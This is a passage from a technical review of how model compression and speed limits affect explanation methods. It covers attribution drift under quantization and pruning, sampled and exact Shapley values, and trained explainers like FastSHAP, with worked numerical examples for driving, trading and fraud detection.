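Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, took photographs that a network classified correctly before quantization and wrongly afterwards, and compared the Grad-CAM heatmaps of the two versions. At INT8, the average correlation between the heatmaps was negative for all five networks, ranging from −0.63 to −0.05. The overlap between the strongest fifths of the two heatmaps was generally below 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and two randomly chosen fifths would score 0.11. Some of this disagreement may come from the test itself. The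 networks chose between only two classes, such as pizza and steak, so evidence for one was evidence against the other. If each heatmap showed the evidence for its own network's answer, the two would differ even if both networks used the same features.

### How rounding can reorder the features

A compressed network can also give the right answer for a different reason than the original network did. For example, a trading model might multiply three inputs by their weights, add the results and buy if the total is positive. An engineer rounds the weights to 4-bit integers (INT4) from −7 to 7. The largest weight has an absolute value of 0.70, so the scale is 0.1.

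| Input | Value | Original weight | Contribution | Rounded weight | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus of buy orders | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.306 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Last price change | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.260 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 0.1 | −0.70 | −0.070 | −0.7 | −0.07 |
| Total | | | 0.496 | | 0.50 |

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values both return exactly these contributions. The total barely changes and both versions of the model buy, but the most important input changes from the surplus of buy orders to the last price change. Each attribution is correct for its own version. A trader who received the original model's explanation for the compressed model's decision would watch the wrong signal, and accuracy tests would not reveal the mistake.

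At INT8, the two main contributions would be 0.308 and 0.259, and their order would not change. Rounding can shift a weight by up to 7% of the largest weight at INT4, but only 0.4% at INT8. Within a single layer, INT8 can therefore reverse the order of two features only if their contributions are nearly equal. In a deep network, the rounding errors from many layers can add up.

### Heatmaps before and after compression

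In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) say they were the first to show that compression distorts attributions. They compressed a VGG16 network trained on everyday photographs and compared Grad-CAM heatmaps only where a network's prediction was correct. In this comparison, a similarity of 1 means that two heatmaps have the same pattern.

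| Network | Weights | Accuracy score | Similarity to original heatmap | Strongest point on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.2 million | 91.8 | | 80.2% |
| After unstructured pruning | 0.53 million | 87.4 | 0.79 | 75.4% |
| After distillation | 0.29 million | 76.9 | 0.56 | 67.3% |

The distilled student was also a much worse classifier, so these results don't separate a change in the reasons for its predictions from a loss of ability. A test on ImageNet came closer, because removing 60% of the weights lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The similarity stayed at 0.975. Park and colleagues suspect that ImageNet is an easy case because most of its photographs have one object in the middle.

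Rabbi and colleagues provide stronger evidence, since quantization reduced their networks' accuracy only slightly. They used pictures of bikes and bicycles from Bangladesh as well as the food photographs. The table shows the average correlation between the heatmaps of the original and the quantized network.

| Network | Grad-CAM, INT8 | Grad-CAM, INT4 | LIME, INT8 | LIME, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
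| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

The choice of network mattered more than the number of bits. DenseNet161 at INT4 stayed closer to its original than ResNet18 did at INT8. The two least stable networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, were designed to be small and fast, so they are likely choices for a car's computer. For EfficientNet-B0 at INT8, the strongest fifths of the LIME heatmaps had an overlap of 0.14, hardly above chance. LIME's random sampling may account for some of the differences, but the DenseNet161 result shows that its effect can be small.

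The experiment rounded only the weights, which is probably why Grad-CAM still worked on the quantized networks. TensorRT also rounds the values passed between layers when it runs in INT8, so heatmaps could change more in a real deployment.

The evidence on pruning is mixed. *DNN Pruning and Its Effects on Robustness*, by Mantowksy, Mualla and colleagues at the car supplier ZF, compared an object detector's heatmaps before and after pruning. For one detected person, the correlation was 0.85 after 25% pruning and 0.64 after 50%, with more of the background contributing to the detection. In *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*, Tan (2024) removed only the least important neurons and found that explanations changed dramatically while predictive performance held steady.

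Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, reached a more favourable conclusion with traffic-sign classifiers. They removed 10% to 20% of the weights, then deleted the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest. On American signs, accuracy generally fell faster for the pruned networks than for the original. They interpret this as a sign that the pruned networks' heatmaps were more faithful. On German signs, the accuracy curves overlapped. A faster fall could also mean that a pruned network copes worse with missing pixels, regardless of how the heatmap ranks them. Deleting random pixels from both networks' inputs would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

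*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, pruned ResNet-18 much further. The network's accuracy was 84.2% before pruning and 84.0% with 70% of the weights removed. The heatmaps became sharper up to about 30% pruning. Beyond that, the patterns the network used to recognise parachutes increasingly included water and unrelated textures, and from 50% the heatmaps showed more background. Yet integrated gradients scored best for faithfulness at 50% to 70% pruning. The heatmaps may have looked worse because the network had begun to use the background.

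Demetriou and colleagues tested networks that label street and indoor scenes and estimate distances. Grad-CAM's faithfulness held up until pruning had removed 75% to 90% of the network, depending on the task and the type of pruning. By then the predictions had usually deteriorated too, so a team would be unlikely to deploy such a network.

### Training a compressed network to keep its heatmaps

Park and colleagues proposed to train the compressed network on the original's heatmaps as well as on the task. Their method adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

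$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\left\lVert \frac{M_s}{\lVert M_s\rVert} - \frac{M_t}{\lVert M_t\rVert}\right\rVert$$

$M_s$ is the heatmap of the compressed network, $M_t$ is that of the original, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing each map by its own size makes the penalty depend only on the pattern. For the distilled student, the best version of the method raised the similarity from 0.56 to 0.84 and the accuracy score from 76.9 to 80.9. Some of the benefit carried over to attribution methods not used in training.

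The method adds time to training but does not slow the finished network. Each pass through the data took about 100 seconds on four GPUs, so the 350 passes of distillation took roughly ten hours and the 480 passes of pruning and retraining took roughly thirteen. The team would have to repeat this work whenever it retrained the original network.

Quantization-aware training may make a heatmap penalty unnecessary. Angelakis trained the medical classifier, which scores each image patch as part of its decision, with and without the penalty. In both versions, the top-scoring tenth of patches before and after conversion to INT8 overlapped by about 97%. This comparison covers only the last step, from simulated to real rounding, so it does not show how far the heatmaps had moved from those of a network trained without rounding.

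In the same study, replacing all the network's weights with random numbers left a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the old and new heatmaps, although the overlap of the top patches fell to chance. Smooth heatmaps can have a high cosine similarity without having much in common.

### Explaining the deployed network

Occlusion and random-mask methods need only the network's outputs, so they can run directly on the INT8 version. Each mask has to change the image substantially, because rounding may leave the output unchanged after a small change.

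For the PyTorch version of the medical classifier, Grad-CAM took 21 ms per image, RISE with 128 masks took 46 ms, occlusion took 81 ms and integrated gradients with 32 steps took 623 ms. On the insertion and deletion tests, occlusion scored 0.107, RISE 0.029, Grad-CAM 0.023 and random heatmaps zero. Occlusion was therefore fast enough to use and comparatively faithful, although the tests may favor it because they also hide parts of the image and measure how the classifier's output changes.

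But this classifier has only 250,000 weights. The fastest detector that Jabbar and colleagues tested took 7 ms per image on a Jetson Nano. At that speed, testing 49 occluded patches would take a third of a second, and testing 2,000 random masks would take 14 seconds. After processing the original image, the detector would have time for 13 masks in a 100 ms frame, so this kind of explanation would have to run in parallel or later.

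A compromise is to explain the copy used in quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding but still allows backward passes. Its gradients are approximate because the backward pass treats rounding as if it had changed nothing. The copy can still match the deployed network closely. In Angelakis's tests, the two gave different answers for only 240 of 964,920 images. The explainer can compare the copy's answer with the recorded decision and withhold the heatmap if they differ. This needs no extra pass because a gradient method already runs the copy forwards.

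### Which network the heatmap should match

Most of these comparisons use the original network's heatmap as the standard, even though the compressed network made the decision being explained. If compression has changed what the network relies on, a faithful heatmap has to change too.

Rabbi and colleagues found some support for this view. They ran deletion and insertion tests on the original and quantized networks, and most scores hardly changed, which means the new heatmaps were usually about as faithful as the old ones. For EfficientNet-B0, the difference between the insertion and deletion scores with LIME was 0.156 for the original and 0.179 at INT8, even though the two sets of heatmaps had a correlation of only 0.228. One exception was VGG19, whose LIME score fell from 0.425 to 0.336 at INT4.

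The paper also infers from the steady scores that quantization did not noticeably change the features behind the original predictions. That doesn't follow, because two networks can rely on different features and each have a faithful heatmap. A better test would delete pixels from the deployed network's input in the order given by the original network's heatmap. If confidence fell as quickly as with the deployed network's own heatmap, the original heatmap would be an adequate substitute. This test could be done before the car is on the road. At 50 deletion steps per image, as in this study, a detector that takes 7 ms per run could test 1,000 images in about six minutes.

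If engineers have checked that a full-precision network recognises pedestrians by their shape, a large change in its heatmaps after compression is a reason to repeat the safety tests. However, agreement between the old and new heatmaps is a poor measure of whether the new ones are correct.

Park and colleagues suggest that a self-driving system trained with their penalty would give accident investigators more accurate attributions. As evidence, they removed the highlighted pixels and retrained a separate classifier, which then performed worse. This shows that the pixels contain information about the objects, but not that the compressed network used them. A heatmap that extends onto the background may be an investigator's most important finding, provided it comes from the version of the network that was driving the car.

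## Approximate explainers and what they lose

Faster chips and smaller models do not reduce the number of passes an explanation needs. Engineers can reduce it by computing a rougher explanation or by training a second network to predict the explanation. The second network takes hours to train, but then needs one pass per decision. Both approaches only estimate what the full method would have returned, so they can be wrong even where the full method is faithful.

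### The error of a sampled Shapley value

A Shapley value is a feature's marginal contribution, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. A sampling explainer draws $m$ orders at random and averages the contributions it finds. If the individual contributions have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their sum has a variance of $m\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $m$ divides the variance by $m^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/m$. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the exact value, is the square root of that:

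$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Ten times the precision therefore takes a hundred times as many orders, and a hundred times as many passes.

For example, a model might output the smaller of two numbers, each with a baseline of zero. If the inputs are 1 and 3, the 1 contributes 0 when it is added first, because the other number is still zero, and 1 when it is added second. Its exact score is the average of these, 0.5, and its contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 across orders. Estimating the score from 25 random orders gives a standard error of 0.1, which falls to 0.01 with 2,500 orders.

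Each order takes one pass per feature, plus one starting pass that all the orders share. For a model with 29 features, 25 orders take 726 passes and 2,500 orders take 72,501. Abolfadl's money-laundering detector has 29 features and scores a typical payment in 0.42 ms. At that speed, the passes would take 0.3 seconds or 30 seconds if they ran one after another, against a budget of 200 ms for the whole decision. (That detector uses boosted trees, which don't need sampling, but a neural network of the same speed would.)

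How much precision is enough depends on the use. Suppose two features have exact scores of 0.30 and 0.25. If each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.1, the explainer ranks them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. With a standard error of 0.01, this happens about once in 5,000 explanations. Naming one dominant feature therefore takes far fewer passes than ranking every feature. The first cuts in the number of samples also add relatively little error, because error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so using a quarter of the samples only doubles it.

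Cleverer sampling makes $\sigma$ smaller but does not change the square root. One technique follows every random order with its reverse. In the two-number example, an order and its reverse always contribute 0 and 1, so a single pair gives the exact answer. Real models seldom cancel so neatly. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, counted how many times four samplers had to run the model to reach the same accuracy on three datasets with 12 to 96 features:

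| Sampler | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200 to 2,000 |
| KernelSHAP, each mask paired with its opposite | 250 to 1,000 |
| Random orders | 300 to 1,000 |
| Random orders, each followed by its reverse | 200 to 500 |

The precision of these explainers is measured against the exact Shapley values, which can themselves summarize the model poorly, as in Delaunay's tests on language models.

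### Fewer steps for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients has no random error, but its scores are inaccurate when it uses few steps. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, noticed that evenly spaced steps waste much of the computation. For one photograph, the network InceptionV3 gave the right class a probability of 0.83 only a quarter of the way from the black baseline to the full image, and 0.89 at the end, so the gradients were small along most of the path.

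Their method divides the path into a few equal intervals and runs a forward pass at each boundary. It then divides the steps among the intervals in proportion to the square root of the change in probability across each one. If the probability rises by 0.81 in the first quarter and by 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 in the others, the quarters get 90, 20, 10 and 10 of 130 steps. Without the square root, the last two quarters would get three steps between them.

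For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, twenty evenly spaced steps gave 0.90 instead of 1. The function changes only in the first half of the path, so with two equal intervals, all twenty steps go to the first. This gives 0.95, the same result as forty evenly spaced steps.

Bhat and Raychowdhury counted the steps needed to keep the gap between the total of the scores and the change in the model's output within a set limit. Their method needed 2.7 times fewer steps than even spacing for a limit of 0.02, and 3.6 times fewer for 0.005. On a Titan Xp GPU, it produced explanations 2.6 to 3.6 times as fast, including the preparatory forward passes, which took 0.2% to 3.2% of the time. Using more than eight intervals made the results worse because some intervals received hardly any steps.

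The method fixes all its steps before the gradient calculations begin, so a GPU can process them in batches. But it allocates the steps using only the probabilities at the interval boundaries. If the probability rises and falls back within one interval, the net change is close to zero, and the method assigns few steps to that interval even though its gradients are large.

A 3.6-fold speedup cuts 100 steps to 28. For a driving planner whose forward pass takes 32.7 ms, 28 forward and backward passes run one after another would still take about 1.8 seconds.

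### Exact Shapley values for trees

Tree models need no sampling. Their output is a sum over leaves, and the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of its terms' Shapley values, so TreeShap can handle each leaf separately. A leaf six levels deep depends on at most six features, so only 64 subsets matter for it, however many features the model has. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each, this takes about 410,000 small calculations, whereas trying every subset of 29 features would take about 537 million runs of the whole model. TreeShap saves further work by not listing the subsets for each leaf.

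Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, timed three explanation methods on a model with 100 trees and five features. The model searches chip designs for hardware trojans, which are hidden malicious circuits. On a single processor thread, TreeShap took 1.10 ms per explanation, LIME took 24.4 ms and finite differences took 0.16 ms. Finite differences means raising each feature slightly and recording how the output changes.

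The number of runs again accounts for most of the difference. Finite differences take six runs of this model, at about 0.027 ms per run. At that rate, LIME's 1,000 runs would take 27 ms. All three methods would fit within the 50 ms target for card fraud, but even the quickest takes about 80 times as long as the fastest trading systems need for a forecast.

Finite differences are poorly suited to trees. A tree's output is flat between thresholds, so a small change in a feature has no effect unless it crosses one. Whitten and colleagues raised each feature by 0.01, but all five features are counts, such as the number of logic levels between a gate and the chip's output. Unless the software rescaled the data, a change of 0.01 should almost never cross a threshold, so the scores should be zero. Their results also list the number of gate inputs as the top feature for finite differences and the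 distance to the output for SHAP, although they report that the two methods give the same feature weights. The 0.16 ms timing is good evidence that the method is fast, but it does little to show that the scores are useful.

LIME and TreeShap also disagreed when explaining the same predictions. Over 11,392 circuit gates, the average correlation between their rankings of the five features was 0.30, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. LIME reports the slopes of a linear model fitted to random variations of the input, while TreeShap divides the actual output among the features, so the two can differ even without sampling error.

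### Carrying a heatmap from one video frame to the next

In a video, an explainer can compute one heatmap slowly and then move it along with the object. *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) presents IncX, a program that does this. For the first frame, IncX runs D-RISE with 1,000 masks. In later frames, the detector finds the objects, and a tracker matches each new box with the old one. IncX then shifts and stretches the old heatmap to match the new box.

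If the box had its centre at $(a, b)$ with width $w$ and height $h$, and now has its centre at $(a', b')$ with width $w'$ and height $h'$, the new heatmap is

$$H_{t+1}(u,v) = H_t\!\left(a + \frac{w}{w'}(u - a'),\; b + \frac{h}{h'}(v - b')\right)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the coordinates of a pixel. If a car's box grows from 100 to 110 pixels wide, a bright spot 20 pixels to the right of the centre moves to 22 pixels from the new centre.

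IncX then searches for a small set of pixels that lets the detector find the object when all other pixels are hidden. It keeps the pixels where the heatmap is brightest and adjusts the cut-off by binary search, starting near the previous frame's cut-off. Each attempt runs the detector once. The final pixel set has therefore passed a test on the current frame, but the heatmap itself has not been tested on that frame.

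Calderón-Peña and colleagues tested three detectors on four collections of driving videos. These are the results with the largest and smallest speedups, and one in between:

| Videos and detector | D-RISE | IncX | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 170.55 s | 1.06 s | 161 |
| KITTI, YOLO | 40.32 s | 2.60 s | 16 |
| nuScenes, RT-DETR | 225.65 s | 38.84 s | 6 |

The IncX paper describes the method as two orders of magnitude faster in most cases and suitable for real time. Only one of the twelve combinations was more than 100 times as fast, and the median speedup was about 14. The times are most likely per frame. If they covered a whole video of 100 frames, D-RISE would have processed each masked image in 1.7 ms, which is implausibly fast for Faster R-CNN. If the times are per frame, even the best one, 1.06 seconds, lasts more than ten frames.

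The moved heatmaps were usually similar to fresh D-RISE heatmaps, with average correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. Most insertion and deletion scores were also close. The worst exception was RT-DETR on nuScenes, where the deletion score rose from 0.030 to 0.118 (lower is better). The sufficient pixel sets agreed less well. For Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, the two sets had only 33% of their combined pixels in common, which means that sets of equal size would share about half of their pixels.

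The formula assumes a rigid object that doesn't rotate, leave the frame or disappear behind something else. Calderón-Peña and colleagues consider this reasonable for driving, but a car turning at a junction rotates, and a walking pedestrian changes shape.

A more serious limitation is that the detector can start relying on different evidence for the same object. Suppose it first detects a pedestrian from the outline of the body and then, as the light changes, from a shadow on the road. IncX would keep highlighting the body, since it only moves the old heatmap. The pixel set might still pass the test, because the body could be sufficient for detection even if the shadow now counts for more.

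A new object has no earlier heatmap, so when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, IncX has to start again with D-RISE. D-RISE took between 40 and 277 seconds in these tests.

### FastSHAP: training a network to predict Shapley values

A trained explainer is a network that takes the same input as the model and returns the scores in one forward pass. The obvious way to train one is to compute Shapley values for thousands of examples and have the network imitate them, but computing the examples would take too long. FastSHAP, from Jethani and colleagues, avoids this by training on the model's outputs for masked inputs. It minimises

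$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,s}\Big[\big(v_{x,y}(s) - v_{x,y}(0) - s^{\top}\phi_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is a class, and $s$ is a mask with a 1 for each feature present. The model's output for class $y$ is $v_{x,y}(s)$ with only those features and $v_{x,y}(0)$ with none. The explainer, with weights $\theta$, returns the scores $\phi_\theta(x,y)$, and $s^{\top}\phi_\theta(x,y)$ is the sum of the scores of the features present. KernelSHAP solves the same least-squares problem separately for each input, whereas FastSHAP solves it once for all inputs.

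Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw an input, a class and a mask at random. Masks with very few or very many features come up most often, as in KernelSHAP.
2. Run the explainer to get a score for each feature.
3. Compare the total of the scores with $v_{x,y}(1) - v_{x,y}(0)$, the change in output from no features to all of them, and spread any gap equally over the features. (This step is optional.)
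4. Run the model on the masked input, and compare the result with the sum of the scores for the features that are present.
5. Adjust the explainer's weights to reduce the squared difference.

For example, a payment might have three features, with a model output of 0.10 when none are included and 0.70 when all three are. The explainer predicts scores of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.09, which total 0.54 instead of the 0.60 difference between those outputs. Spreading the gap equally adds 0.02 to each score, giving 0.32, 0.17 and 0.11. If the mask keeps the first and third features, the scores imply an output of 0.53. If the model returns 0.50, the squared error is 0.0009.

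The explainer that minimises this loss returns exact Shapley values if it has unlimited data, a flexible enough network and the correct total. The proof covers inputs drawn from the training distribution.

Jethani and colleagues first train a surrogate network to imitate the model when input features are masked. The explainer learns from this surrogate, so any mistakes in the surrogate pass into the explanations.

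#### Speed and training time

Jethani and colleagues timed explanations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a V100 GPU. The per-image averages below are their total times divided by 1,000. The removal and retention scores, which are variants of the deletion and insertion tests, measure how often a classifier's prediction still matches the original, so a low removal score and a high retention score are better.

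| Method | Time per image | Training | Removal score | Retention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 2.4 ms | 11.6 hours | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 23 ms | None | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 55 ms | None | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| KernelSHAP | 27 s | None | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| KernelSHAP with the surrogate | 28 s | 6.0 hours | 0.54 | 0.86 |

FastSHAP did better on removal than KernelSHAP, the slow method it approximates, probably because KernelSHAP had not converged. Each image had 196 regions, which made KernelSHAP's estimates for a single image noisy. FastSHAP's training evens out such noise over thousands of images. Computing exact Shapley values for 196 regions is infeasible, so these tests do not show how far any method was from them. On a second image collection, Imagenette, Grad-CAM almost matched FastSHAP on removal (0.52 against 0.51) and needed no training.

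Counting its training, FastSHAP takes less total computing time than KernelSHAP after about 1,500 images, and less than Grad-CAM after about 2 million, or 57 hours of driving at ten frames a second. Each change to the model requires retraining the explainer. For a system with a deadline, the wait for each explanation may matter more than the total computing time. FastSHAP's 2.4 ms per image is an average over 1,000 images, though, and a single image could take longer if the software processed them in batches. The explainer was as large as the ResNet-50 model it explained, so an explainer for a planner with a 32.7 ms forward pass might take about as long to run as the planner, which would still fit within a 100 ms frame.

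### Other trained explainers

#### CoRTX

Training on exact Shapley values can give better results than training with FastSHAP's loss, if enough of them are available. *CoRTX* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number needed. It masks each training input in many random ways and picks the masked copy that changes the model's output least. An encoder learns to give the input and this copy similar internal representations, and to give other inputs different ones. A small network then learns to turn the representations into scores, using Shapley values for as little as 5% of the training data.

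On two tabular datasets, CoRTX was more accurate than FastSHAP at about the same speed. On CIFAR-10, CoRTX scored 0.373 on removal and 0.774 on retention, compared with 0.420 and 0.782 for FastSHAP.

Chuang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the explanation error. Such a bound would be valuable in a safety case, but this one, though correct, is too loose to distinguish a good explanation from one that is all zeros. It includes the term $\sqrt{M}\,\gamma$, where $M$ is the number of features and $\gamma$ is the length of the input vector multiplied by the model's steepest slope. Training cannot reduce this term. If the reference value of every feature is zero, no feature's true score can exceed its own value times the steepest slope, so the vector of true scores has a length of at most $\gamma$. An explainer that always returned zeros would therefore have an error of at most $\gamma$,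 which is already within the bound.

#### DeepFaith

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) train an explainer on the outputs of other explanation methods. For images, they begin with 14 methods, remove near-duplicates and discard any explanation that does badly on any of ten faithfulness tests. The explainer first learns to imitate the remaining explanations. It then trains directly on the model's behaviour, so that the scores of a set of features match the change in output when those features are removed.

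On ImageNet photographs, the approximate explainer took 3.1 ms per explanation, against 13.8 ms for Grad-CAM and 95 ms for integrated gradients. It had the best or joint best average rank in all twelve comparisons, but the setup favored it in two ways. The ten tests that ranked the methods were also used to filter the training data, and the LIME and KernelSHAP explanations of images used only 10 samples each, far too few to estimate separate scores for a large number of image patches.

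Guo and colleagues recommend the method for stock trading, among other uses. Their fastest explainer, for a small network on health data, took 0.117 ms. That is quick enough for most trading, but almost 60 times as long as the fastest audited forecasts take.

DeepFaith does not query the model after training, so its speed does not depend on the model's size. It also always gives the same input the same explanation, even after an engineer has replaced or compressed the model. Such changes can be easy to overlook. When Abolfadl converted a fraud model to another file format, its scores changed by less than one ten-millionth on average, but 0.26% of its decisions changed and the number of alerts rose by 12%. DeepFaith would have given the same explanations for the altered decisions as it gave before the conversion.

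#### ShapPFN

Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, build the explainer into the model. Their network, ShapPFN, uses labelled rows of a table as examples to classify other rows. Its output is a base value plus one score per feature, and a penalty during training pushes the scores towards Shapley values.

Averaged over 14 datasets, ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds to explain its own predictions, while KernelSHAP took 610 seconds to explain the same network. Each time appears to cover 50 rows, which would be about 1.2 ms per row for ShapPFN and 12 seconds for KernelSHAP. ShapPFN's scores accounted for about 96% of the variation in KernelSHAP's (R-squared 0.963). Producing explanations did not make the predictions worse. ShapPFN's average accuracy score of 0.848 matched that of a similar network without explanations, though TabPFN v2, a leading model of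 this type, scored 0.872.

When Sena and Azevedo left out the penalty, the R-squared fell to 0.179, although the scores still added up exactly to the prediction. A correct total is therefore little evidence that the individual scores are right. The same applies to FastSHAP when it spreads the gap between the total and the prediction over the features, because this corrects the total whatever scores the explainer produces.

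ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so a bank would have to replace its existing model to use it. Sena and Azevedo also limited the comparison with KernelSHAP to datasets with few features, because KernelSHAP was too slow on the others.

#### KONTOGRAPH

Abolfadl trained an explainer that scores earlier payments by how much they contributed to a money-laundering alert. The slower method searches for the payments whose removal changes the result most. It took a median of 575.6 ms, nearly three times the 200 ms allowed for the whole decision, while the trained explainer took 2.38 ms.

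Abolfadl then compared the two on 57 alerts. The overlap between their five most important payments was 0.904, where 1 is perfect, but the correlation between their rankings was −0.038, or practically none. Neither number measured the explainer's quality, because the median alert had only one earlier payment to choose from. Both methods had to name that payment, so the overlap was 1. Correlation is undefined for a ranking of one item, and the software recorded it as zero. Abolfadl reports this as a null result and recommends publishing the number of candidates next to such scores.

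In a test of 2,000 payments, the explanation stage had a p99 of 1.87 ms, but only the 98 payments that raised an alert received an explanation. Twenty of the 2,000 payments can exceed the p99, and all twenty would be among those 98, so 1.87 ms is closer to the 80th percentile for explained payments than to the 99th. The test also used the boosted-tree detector, because Abolfadl has not yet deployed the more accurate model that analyses the network of payments.

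### Errors on unusual inputs

The spread of a sampling explainer's results shows how uncertain its estimate is. A trained explainer returns one set of scores with no indication of uncertainty. Calderón-Peña and colleagues object that a trained explainer would need an explanation of its own, but in practice people mainly need to know when the explainer is wrong.

The training loss is an average, so rare inputs have little influence on it. If snow scenes make up 0.1% of the training images and the squared error on them is ten times the average, they account for only 1% of the loss. Scenes missing from the training data have no influence. An investigator is likely to ask about such inputs, because the driving or trading model is also most likely to fail on them.

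This argument is based on how training works, and direct measurements are lacking. The main tests of FastSHAP, CoRTX and DeepFaith use held-out examples from the same datasets as the training data, so they measure the error on familiar inputs. The ShapPFN result is somewhat encouraging, because the model was trained only on synthetic tables and still agreed with KernelSHAP on real ones, but the example rows and the test rows came from the same dataset. A useful experiment would be to train an explainer on daytime driving and compare its explanations with those from a long KernelSHAP run on snow, fog and darkness.

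#### Flagging doubtful explanations

In *Selective Explanations*, Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) try to detect bad explanations as they occur. In one of their examples, a language model classified a lukewarm restaurant review as negative. A slow, high-quality explainer picked out the words "not amazing", but the trained explainer missed them and wrongly highlighted "Better than".

Paes and colleagues propose two signals that warn when an approximate explanation may be inaccurate. The first is how much the scores for the same input vary across several explainers trained from different random starting points. The second is the explainer's error as predicted by a separate network, which is trained using sampled explanations as the reference. They report that both signals come close to an ideal signal computed from the high-quality explanation itself.

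The user decides what share of cases should keep the quick explanation, say 95%. For the rest, the system also runs a sampling explainer and blends the two results:

$$\hat\phi = \lambda\,\phi_{\text{trained}} + (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{sampled}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on the strength of the warning. Suppose the squared error is 0.3 for the trained explainer and 0.1 for the sampled one, and the sampling errors are random and independent of the trained explainer's. The best weight is 0.25, which gives the blend a squared error of 0.075, lower than that of either explainer alone.

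The blend arrives late, however. At FastSHAP's and KernelSHAP's speeds on CIFAR-10, 95% of the explanations would take 2.4 ms, but the other 5%, for the inputs the system rated most doubtful, would take about 27 seconds, which would also be the p99. A program that checks driving decisions could instead respond to the warning by ignoring the heatmap for that frame.

The warning signals can also fail on unusual inputs. Explainers trained on the same data may all make the same mistake, in which case they agree and raise no warning. The network that predicts errors is also a trained model and has the same blind spots. Paes and colleagues set the threshold on familiar data, so if 5% of inputs normally need a slow explanation, that share could become far larger in a snowstorm and create a queue.

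Testing the scores on the model is a more direct check. Roy and Singh's system does this with 15 altered inputs before it reuses a stored explanation. The same check should work for a trained explainer, because the model's outputs do not depend on where the scores came from. Fifteen passes are too many for a planner that needs 32.7 ms for each, but an explainer running in parallel could complete them shortly after the decision.

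An investigator with the recorded input and the right version of the model can run the full method and disregard the quick explanation. The quick explanation is most dangerous when it is the only record kept.

### Passes, times and losses

The times in this table come from different models and computers, so they show only the rough scale.

| Method | Passes per explanation | Time | What is lost |
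|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200 to 2,000 on tables of data | 27 s per CIFAR-10 image | Precision, which improves only with the square root of the passes |
| Random orders with their reverses | 200 to 500 on tables of data | In proportion to the passes | Precision, but less of it per pass |
| Integrated gradients, uneven steps | 2.7 to 3.6 times fewer steps | 2.6 to 3.6 times faster | Accuracy where the output rises and falls within an interval |
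| TreeShap | None; it works through the trees | 1.10 ms | No precision, but it works only for trees |
| Finite differences on trees | One per feature, plus one | 0.16 ms | Most effects that lie beyond the nearest threshold |
| LIME | 1,000 | 24.4 ms | Precision, and any effect that a straight line cannot describe |
| IncX | The usual detection and a short search, after 1,000 masks for the first frame | 1.06 to 38.84 s | Changes in the detector's reasons |
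| FastSHAP | 1, through the explainer | 2.4 ms, after 11.6 hours of training | Any sign of how large the error is |
| DeepFaith | 1, through the explainer | 3.1 ms, after training | Any effect of later changes to the model |
| ShapPFN | 1, shared with the prediction | 0.06 s, apparently for 50 rows | The freedom to choose another model |
| Abolfadl's trained explainer | 1, through the explainer | 2.38 ms, after training | Unknown, because the tests had too few candidates |
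| Selective explanations | 1 or a few, plus sampling for doubtful cases | Short for most inputs, long for the rest | Timely explanations of doubtful cases |

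## Explanations produced together with the decision

A separate explainer starts after the decision, however fast it runs. A model can instead give an explanation as part of its own output, such as a score for each traffic rule or a sentence like "Slowing down for the cyclist", so no second procedure has to run in real time.

Producing the explanation together with the decision helps with timing, but it does not make the explanation faithful. Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, argue that producing both in one forward pass "eliminates potential mismatches", but they do not test this. Their network reads the steering command from one internal element and starts the explanation from another, so the command and the explanation could still disagree. They also describe the system as real-time without giving a latency.

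### A planner that scores its own path against six rules

*Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents the Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner. A diffusion planner starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a path for the car. This one also outputs a "pressure" for each of six rules: avoid collisions, stay in the lane, keep to the speed limit, stay within the car's physical limits, drive smoothly and make progress along the route.

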